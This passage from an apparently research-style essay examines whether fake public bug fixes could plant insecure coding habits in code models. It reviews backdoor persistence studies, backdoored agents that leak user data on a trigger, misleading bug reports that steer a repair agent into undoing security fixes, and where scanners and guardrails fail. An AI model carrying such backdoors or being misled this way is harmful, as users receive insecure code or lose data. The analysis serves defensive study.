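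Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for patches like this in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The researchers confirmed 170 insecure patches that had passed the functional checks, or 16.5% of the runs. Of these patches, 48.2% left out a necessary protection, 30.6% introduced a new weakness, and the rest had inadequate protection. The true number is probably higher, because people reviewed only the patches that automatic security checks had flagged.

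### How often working code is insecure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a harder test called SusVibes. (They are a different group from the one that made exercises out of pull requests.) Each of its 186 tasks comes from a real project in which a programmer wrote a feature insecurely and someone later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning security. They ran the project's functional tests on the result, along with security tests based on the later fix. The original programmer's version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests.

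Endor Labs, a security company, has since run newer models on these tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the results as of September.

| Source | Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Compagna | Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67% |
| Compagna | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
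| Compagna | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Endor Labs told the agents to follow good security practice, left out tasks with unreasonably strict tests, and gave no credit for solutions that an agent had copied or remembered. Even so, newer models clearly write more secure code than older ones. But Fable 5.1 improved on Opus 5 mostly by writing working code more often, and the insecure share of that code hardly changed.

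These rates are higher than for programming in general because a person had already got every task wrong. Other measurements also find a large gap between working and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a study in which four models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the weakness that the task was designed to test. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 models tested by the security company Veracode passed 56% of its security checks. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described progress as slow by late October, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead.

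Security companies paid for most of these measurements and have an interest in alarming results. But SusVibes, which came from university researchers, also found a large gap, and nobody had knowingly poisoned any of the models. Any effect of fake bug fixes would have to be noticeable on top of this existing gap.

### How long planted behaviour lasts

Souly and colleagues tested how well a backdoor survives further pretraining on clean data. They poisoned Pythia until it almost always switched from English to German after the trigger, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same amount of the effect. How quickly the backdoor weakened also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but with only three cases they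 drew no conclusions about why.

These runs were short compared with real pretraining. The main test started from a copy of Pythia about halfway through its 143,000 training steps. Even 3,000 clean steps would be only about 4% of the remaining training, so it's unclear whether the backdoor would have lasted to the end.

The order of the fine-tuning data strongly affected whether the backdoor survived. When Souly and colleagues mixed harmless examples with the poisoned ones, the backdoor in Llama hardly weakened. When about 100,000 harmless examples came after the poisoned ones, its success rate fell to nearly zero. This is encouraging for developers, since post-training usually comes after training on public bug fixes.

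Examples that contradicted the backdoor worked in much smaller numbers. The researchers wrote 2,000 in which a user asked a question in German and got an answer in English. About 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the full set cut it almost to zero in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to contradict, while a developer who doesn't know that a model has a backdoor could only do so by luck.

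Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they don't claim that they would. They describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. In Yiming Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived two common kinds of post-training, but one that made it obey harmful requests mostly did not.

There is less evidence about poisoning without a trigger. Instruction training removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted, but there is no particular reason to expect training that barely covers security to remove insecure coding behaviour.

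### Deliberate backdoors and backdoors learned from public data

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have them. One group of models normally wrote secure code but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned a particular year. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that safety training by examples and by reward failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models, and training by examples was the most effective remedy.

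Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour that a model has already firmly learned. They had full control of the training that planted the behaviour, so their results don't show that strangers could plant one by publishing documents.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) also started with firmly planted backdoors. They fine-tuned agents that browse the web or handle customer-service requests, using data in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned. When an agent encountered the trigger, it leaked the user's information. Further fine-tuning on clean data improved the agents' ordinary work but left the backdoors almost intact.

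| Experiment | How the model learned the backdoor | Later training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Fine-tuning, half the data poisoned | Up to 5,000 clean examples | Over 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | Fine-tuning, a quarter poisoned | A clean version of the same data | 100% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning, about 1% or 2% poisoned | 100 or more contradicting examples | Below 30% |
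| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Poison added partway through pretraining | 2,000 contradicting examples | Almost 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Pretraining from scratch, 0.1% poisoned | Clean post-training | 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger |

The table shows that "backdoors survive safety training" is too broad a conclusion to draw from *Sleeper Agents*. Because the experiments differ in both the amount of poisoned data and the kind of later training, we can't tell from the table which matters more.

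The last row, which counts the best of 32 attempts, shows that a backdoor learned in pretraining can survive later training. But that took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, and 250 documents had no effect.

Boisvert and colleagues did not train their agents with reinforcement learning, which commercial agents normally get. They doubt that it would help remove the backdoors if the reward depended only on finishing the task, since their backdoored agents did the tasks about as well as clean ones.

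### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues for finding backdoors in finished models. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does, or to train anything. But the method requires the model's files, so it works for open-weight models and not for models that outsiders can only use over the internet.

The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. The trigger often appears in these continuations, so the scanner picks out pieces of text that recur.

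It then places each piece before ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from the answers it would give without the piece. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most suspicious pieces changes the model's output enough to count as a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that always produced the same sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. In one of those five, it recovered a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

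These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but the samples are small. With no false alarms on 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 25%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The method found five of six insecure-code backdoors, which gives a 95% interval for its detection rate of 36% to nearly 100%.

The test for insecure code also can't detect a trigger if more than half of a model's ordinary code is already vulnerable, because it requires the trigger to at least double the share of vulnerable code. This wasn't a problem in the experiment, since the models had been trained to write safe code without the trigger.

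Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, that backdoors producing insecure code are harder to detect because the output varies, and that it may miss other kinds. It recommends the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied mainly fixed trigger phrases, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning. A model pretrained on data that includes a few hundred poisoned documents may not have memorised them well enough to repeat them.

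*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor that responded to a kind of conversation about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner would have much less relevant text to analyse when a trigger is based on meaning, though the paper didn't test the complete scanner.

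Other researchers have looked for triggers inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's meaning-based trigger when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a known trigger and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features didn't necessarily control the behaviour, although switching off certain other features could suppress it. An auditor without triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones couldn't use this method.

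### Defences against the backdoored agents

Boisvert and colleagues also tested several defences against their attacks. The table gives the share of poisoned samples or malicious actions each defence caught, followed by the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The ranges cover the models they tried.

| Defence | Web browsing | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrail models screening the training data | 0.1–7.5% caught, 0.1–9.3% wrongly flagged | 0–7.8% caught, 0.2–51.8% wrongly flagged |
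| A detector based on changes to the model's weights | 100% caught, 100% wrongly flagged | 100% caught, 97% wrongly flagged |
| Three GPT-5 models judging the agent's actions | 29–100% caught, none wrongly flagged | 0–87.5% caught, 34–89% wrongly flagged |

Guardrail models are language models that screen for harmful content, and the poisoned samples didn't look harmful on their own. In a second attack, which poisoned the data less directly, one guardrail model flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web samples with no false alarms, but the researchers estimated that enough poisoned samples would remain for the attack to work. Two guardrails that monitored the agents as they worked also made little difference.

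The weight-based detector flagged nearly everything, so its perfect detection rate means very little. It learns normal activity from a sample of harmless data, and that sample didn't resemble the agents' real tasks closely enough. A better sample might have helped, but an auditor who receives a finished model may not have one.

The GPT-5 judges' performance depended on the setting as much as the method. One detected every malicious action in web browsing without a false alarm, but none in customer service. Sending information to another system can be a legitimate part of customer service, so recognizing when it isn't requires understanding the whole conversation. None of these tests involved insecure code, which may differ from secure code by a single missing line.

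### Auditing for a habit without a trigger

An untriggered habit is in one way easier to find than a backdoor, because it appears whenever the model gets the right kind of task. An auditor doesn't have to guess a secret phrase, and an ordinary security benchmark might be enough to find it.

Planted behaviour is hard to recognise as unusual. SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness. Suppose all the types were equally common, and a poisoned model went from writing insecure code 10% of the time to 50% on one of them. Its overall rate of insecure code would rise by only about half a percentage point, which is too small to notice.

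The auditor could test each type separately. Running about 20 tasks of one type on each of two models, one poisoned and one clean, would usually reveal a jump from 10% to 50%, but SusVibes has only two or three tasks per type on average. Even with enough tasks, about four of the 79 types would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the test on new tasks would eliminate most of these false leads.

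Auditors would also have trouble finding a clean model for comparison. Models from different companies make different mistakes for innocent reasons, and an earlier version from the same company may have learned from the same fake fixes. With a backdoor, the auditor can compare the same model's output with and without the trigger. If adding a meaningless phrase doubles the amount of insecure code, that is strong evidence that something is wrong, whereas a model that often omits permission checks looks like many other models.

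The insecure code might come from the project an agent is working on rather than from training. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) found that agents copy weaknesses from the surrounding code. In C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. When agents added a new application beside existing ones, insecure code in the existing ones reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4%.

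When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. In 69.9% of cases, they also recognised the vulnerability they had just written. These explanations may be wrong, but the comparison between secure and insecure projects doesn't depend on them. An auditor who wants to test for a habit from training should therefore use projects whose existing code is secure.

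### Tracing code back to a bug fix

An auditor who finds a suspicious habit next looks for the training examples behind it. The simplest method is to search the training data for text that resembles the model's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues could do this because they had the data they used to plant the backdoors. They generated 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of one model, and many closely matched particular poisoned examples. An outside auditor of a commercial model normally doesn't have access to the training data.

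The best evidence that current models remember individual public fixes comes from the Endor Labs tests. Endor Labs counts an agent as cheating if it recalls the historical fix instead of working out its own, and uses automatic checks and a language model to identify such cases. Compagna reports 17 confirmed cases of cheating for Fable 5.1, 38 for Opus 5 and 40 for Fable 5.0. Of the 17 cases for Fable 5.1, 16 involved recall from training. Removing the memorised solutions lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%.

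Public fixes evidently reach production models, and some leave recognisable traces. This supports the early steps in the chain, but only for honest fixes, many of them to widely discussed vulnerabilities. Endor Labs also inferred the recall from the agents' behaviour without seeing the training data, so a few cases may be wrong.

Each answer was also compared with a known fix, whereas an auditor investigating an insecure habit would have to search millions of fixes without knowing what to look for. In 12 of the 17 cases, Fable 5.1 recalled part of the fix and then wrote something different, which makes even a known source harder to recognise. A habit learned from hundreds of fake fixes might not resemble any one of them.

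A stronger test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the planted behaviour disappears. Removing one fix at a time would probably make no visible difference, since each contributes so little. The developer would have to remove the whole suspected group at once, so they would already need a good idea of who had published it. Good records of where each fix came from would be more useful once someone has discovered a fake one.

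### Checking the code a model writes

Users can protect themselves without knowing why a model wrote insecure code, by scanning it, testing it and having someone review it before it goes into their software. Static analysis and review by language models have the same weaknesses here as when they screen training data, but there is far less code to check and the whole project is available.

Asking the model to be careful helps only a little. Vechev found that such a prompt reduced the copying of vulnerabilities but didn't stop it. Zhao and colleagues had agents identify likely weaknesses before writing code, or told them which ones to avoid. This made the code more secure, but the share of solutions that worked fell by about seven percentage points.

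A second agent can try to repair what the first one wrote. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 97.3% of the tasks in an existing test of vulnerability repair. The paper warns that the agent may have remembered the published patches or made only superficial repairs. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on 353 tasks that required them to find and repair vulnerabilities. The best agent, GLM-5.3, fully succeeded in only 28.3% of its runs. Agents often repaired part of the problem, so a second pass is useful but doesn't make the code safe to accept without checking.

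Some agent systems in the study by Bai and colleagues had a built-in reviewer, and none of these reviewers stopped the 170 confirmed insecure patches. This result is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers counted only patches that were still insecure at the end, which leaves out any weaknesses the reviewers caught earlier. But all the roles in each system used the same model, and a reviewer with the same insecure habit as the patch writer is unlikely to flag it.

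Human review remains the most expensive check. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1's patches in the Endor Labs test needed about $7,800 of human review, nearly 12 times the $672 it cost to generate them. The reviewers had to read every patch because they couldn't tell in advance which were secure.

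## Why an attacker might choose another route

Planting fake bug fixes is a slow and uncertain way to get insecure code into other people's software. An attacker could instead take over a developer's account, mislead a coding agent while it works, or tamper with the data and files that people use to adapt a finished model. *Hidden in the Comments* similarly distinguishes between malicious input in a code model's training data, in the developer's prompt, and in material the model reads during a task. In 2026 several groups used public repositories to attack developers directly, and some got results within days.

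### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, a self-spreading program that steals the passwords and keys developers use for their code and cloud services. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how it spread in early June 2026. On 1 June the attackers published infected versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm. They had hijacked the publishing process, so the packages carried valid signatures. By 5 June they were putting malicious code directly into GitHub repositories, where it could run as soon as a developer opened the project in certain coding tools.

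That day GitHub's automated system disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) says the worm had compromised all 73. But Microsoft told the outlet that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potential malicious content, and had restored them all after review. So fewer than 73 may have contained the worm. Microsoft also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from the repositories.

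The attackers used an account that had already published an infected Microsoft package on 19 May. According to NSFOCUS, either nobody had replaced the account's credentials in the 17 days since, or the worm had stolen them again. The malicious commit would have made a crude fake bug fix, because its message described a program change it didn't contain and it was dated 2020. But the attackers needed it to work only briefly, while a fake fix has to look sound until a model developer collects it.

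### PolinRider and rewritten commits

PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, reached many more repositories. The security company Apiiro counted at least 7,609, belonging to 2,330 accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). The attackers hit 2,040 of them between 27 October and 6 November, or about 185 a day. They infect a developer's computer, sometimes through a fake job offer, and then use the developer's access to put malware in that person's repositories. The malware steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

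Most victims are individuals. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider blast radius grows* found that 2,260 of the 2,417 repositories in an earlier round belonged to personal accounts. But the campaign also affected code that other people build on. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider jumps the fence* reports traces of it in more than 80 modules for the programming language Go.

PolinRider's malware alters commits that the developer has already made and keeps the original author, message and date. This makes those fields weaker evidence of where code came from. Names and email addresses were already easy to fake (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025). PolinRider's changes also come from the real author's account, so checking the name against the account wouldn't reveal them. A dataset builder who trusts commits dated before 2022 could collect code that an attacker added in 2026. An earlier review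 wouldn't help either, because the reviewers read a different version.

The changes do leave traces. Git, the software that records commits, calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, so an altered commit gets a new identifier and no longer matches older copies of the repository. Developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, say they discovered a similar attack because GitHub had automatically noted on some pull requests that someone had overwritten their history (Openwall, 2026). GitHub's records showed malicious changes to five Plone repositories. One of these changes reached a main branch in a commit falsely dated to December. The developers don't link the attack to PolinRider in their message.

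Attackers also target the tools that developers install. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious versions of Microsoft's software for building agents appeared on PyPI and stole credentials. *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a fake coding extension that gave attackers lasting access to a computer. In both cases, the attacker could benefit as soon as someone installed the software.

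### Bug reports that mislead repair agents

Some projects let an agent write a patch when somebody reports a bug, so an attacker can submit a misleading report and leave the agent to write the insecure code. Przymus, Happe and Cito tested this in 2025 on isolated copies of five well-known Python projects (*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, 2026). They used a language model to write 51 reports and gave them to SWE-agent, a leading repair system at the time, running Claude Sonnet 4.

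SWE-agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. All 13 reports meant only to waste time and computing power succeeded, as did 33 of the 38 (87%) meant to cause a security problem. Of the 14 reports in which the attacker asked the agent to undo an earlier security fix, 13 worked.

Przymus and colleagues also tried several defences:

| Defence | Reports or patches flagged, out of 51 |
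|---|---|
| Best single filter, before the repair | 24 (47%) |
| CodeQL, after the repair | 0 |
| Comments by GitHub Copilot, after the repair | 30 (58%) |
| Best filter and Copilot together | 35 (68%) |

The figure for Copilot is generous because it counts any comment that mentioned a security concern, and Copilot was confident in such a comment on only one patch. A person would still have had to read the comments and decide whether to reject the patch. The projects' own tests helped little, since 35 of the patches caused no new test failures.

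The attack was also cheap. Each report cost about $0.0003 to write and about $0.003 to check with the best filter, and each repair attempt by the agent cost $0.87. But the experiment stopped before any maintainer could merge a patch. Experienced reviewers found the reports plausible at first glance but thought a closer look could stop most of them. The model is also old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

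Vechev found that an agent can also copy a weakness from the code around it without anyone misleading it. An insecure fix in a project could therefore affect new code there immediately, without any training. *SoK* (2025), however, found that models generally didn't reproduce vulnerabilities after seeing a single insecure example. Both results may be right, because an agent working in a large project has more reason to imitate existing code than a model that has just read one example.

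### Poisoned datasets and model files

Many organisations adapt an open-weight model instead of training their own, using datasets and model files downloaded from other people. The poisoned datasets and checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues warned about could make a coding agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. This threat is more direct than a model that writes insecure code, because the agent itself does the damage.

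Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in three ways: poisoning the fine-tuning data, starting from a base model that already had a backdoor, and manipulating the environment that produced an agent's training examples. All three worked, and a small number of poisoned examples could be enough for a success rate above 80%.

An attacker who can change a model file may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers created a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the model's computing units. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that this required no retraining. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect the edits by looking for unusual values in the file. That defence wouldn't work against fake bug fixes, because ordinary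 training spreads their effect through the model along with everything else it learns.

An attacker who distributes a poisoned model can test it first and release it only if the attack works. They then have to persuade people to use it, or break into an account that people already trust. A fake bug fix could reach the existing users of a popular model, but the attacker has no control over how developers train that model.

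### How the routes compare

The table compares the routes broadly. Its entries are judgements based on the incidents and experiments described so far, and individual attacks will differ.

| Route | Delay | Control over the result | Feedback | Exposure | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bug fixes planted for training | Months or years | Very little | Almost none | Low at first, but the fix may stay public | Possibly every user of a model |
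| Malware spread through a stolen account or package | Minutes to weeks | High | Stolen data arrives | High once someone notices | People who open or install the code |
| Misleading bug reports | As long as a repair and review take | Fairly high | The patch is often public | The report is public | One project and its users |
| Poisoned datasets for fine-tuning | Until someone trains on them | Moderate | Attacker can run trials beforehand | The dataset remains as evidence | Users of models trained on it |
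| Tampered model files | Until someone runs them | High | Attacker can test the file beforehand | The file remains as evidence | Users of that file |

Fake bug fixes are a poor choice for an attacker who wants passwords or money. The attack is slow and provides no feedback, and even if it succeeds, it only makes some future software easier to break into. The attacker would still have to find that software and exploit it.

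### The case for planted fixes

The main attraction of planted fixes is their possible reach. Miasma had to enter one repository after another, while a popular code model writes software for a great many people. The model could write the same weakness into projects the attacker has never heard of, including private ones.

The effect might extend to several models, but the evidence that models share weaknesses may not apply to planted fixes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models trained on similar public code have roughly the same weaknesses. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Those mistakes presumably reflect patterns common in public code. A few hundred planted fixes would be rare, and companies might differ in whether they filter them out or how much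 weight they give them.

A government might also accept a delay that would deter a criminal. The attacker in the XZ Utils case spent more than two years gaining a position of trust. Banerjee, writing for a think tank's computing-policy newsletter, warns that poisoned training examples can compromise a model's output without leaving obvious traces. But Banerjee describes an adversary with access to the training data, while someone who publishes bug fixes can only hope that a model developer collects them.

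PolinRider is weaker evidence that attackers are patient. Its attackers are linked to a government, but they steal things that are valuable straight away. Still, OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider caused dozens of npm and Go compromises* says nobody yet knows what they ultimately want from the developer accounts they control.

Planting a fake fix also requires no contact with a victim. The attacker doesn't have to steal an account, run malware or operate a server to receive stolen data, which are activities investigators usually trace. If somebody finds the weakness, the attacker can say it was a mistake.

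### Why that reach may be hard to use

The attacker can't choose which model learns from the fake fixes, or what it learns from them. One developer might train on the fixes directly, another might discard them, and a third might use them only as exercises. Even if a model learns the behavior the attacker intended, its users may include the attacker's own government and companies.

If a weakness has no trigger, other attackers can also exploit it, and security researchers can find it by testing the model or scanning the code it writes. The more software the weakness affects, the more chances they have. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and attributed it to shared models. This repetition helps an attacker search for victims, but it also lets a defender who has found one case search for the rest.

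A backdoor would hide the weakness during ordinary use, but the attacker would have to get the trigger into a victim's input. That would remove much of the advantage of not having to interact with victims.

Code models already write a lot of insecure code, so an attacker who would be satisfied with any weakness would gain little from planting fake fixes. Planting them would be worth the trouble mainly for someone who needed a particular weakness that models don't already produce often enough.

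### Insecure patches that models write themselves

Insecure fixes can reach future models without an attacker. A coding agent can write an insecure patch, which a maintainer merges and a developer later collects to train another model. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) mentions this as a possible feedback loop. Researchers have measured several of its steps, but no published study seems to have followed insecure patches through the whole loop.

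There is certainly enough material. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories and found that agents were making over 320,000 identifiable commits a month by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI use in 17% of recent pull requests in repositories for AI research and development. Both figures are minimums, because many tools leave no trace. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier that recognises AI-written code by its style and estimated that AI had written over 30% of new Python functions by US programmers on GitHub by the end of 2024.

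Filtering out commits from bot accounts would miss most of this code. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from its bot account. The rest had other signs, such as a line in the commit message crediting Claude. A dataset builder would have to look for those signs too, and would still miss code whose author had removed them.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysis before and after 302,579 AI-written commits. Of these, 5,142 (1.7%) introduced at least one possible security problem. The commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The study didn't include human commits, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

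If the same rate applied to the 320,000 commits a month, about 5,400 a month would introduce a possible security problem. This is a very rough estimate because Liu and colleagues studied only three languages and repositories with at least 100 stars. Still, 5,400 is more than 20 times the 250 planted fixes in the screening example. The problems cover many kinds of weakness, but a single rule about unsafe file paths accounted for 38% of them. Some will be false alarms, since about 14% of the issues of all kinds that the researchers checked by hand weren't real.

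Review may do little to remove these patches. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used Semgrep to check 675 AI-written pull requests that dealt with security. Their results for individual agents add up to the following totals:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a newly introduced warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
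| Rejected | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

The merged pull requests were about as likely to have a warning as the rejected ones, so keeping only merged changes would barely have reduced the share with warnings. The warnings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, though, and more than a third concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which a maintainer may reasonably consider harmless.

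Other measurements are more reassuring. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of the AI-written "silent" pull requests it examined caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that fixes one weakness and adds another would also count as no net change, but most of these changes probably had nothing to do with security. Maintainers also repair some mistakes later. Liu and colleagues found that only 22.7% of the problems they tracked remained in the latest version of the code, although most of those were matters of style or maintainability. A dataset builder may also have collected the original commit before it was repaired.

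Training on these patches wouldn't necessarily make each new model worse than the last. Suppose people write insecure code at a rate h, models wrote a share f of the training data, and each new model writes insecure code at a times the rate in its training data. After many generations, the rate for new models settles at

h × a(1 − f) / (1 − af),

as long as af is less than 1. If models simply reproduce the rate in their data (a = 1), this equals h, so recirculation makes no difference in the long run. If a is 1.2, the rate settles at 1.25h when models write 17% of the data and 1.5h when they write half, compared with 1.2h when they write none. The 1.2 is invented, and the calculation leaves out screening and security training.

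In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one model on ordinary code and another on code without detectable vulnerabilities, and concluded that secure training data makes a model more reliable. Newer models have done better than older ones in the Endor Labs security tests, even as the amount of AI-written code in public repositories has grown. If recirculated patches are making models less secure, other improvements have so far outweighed the effect.
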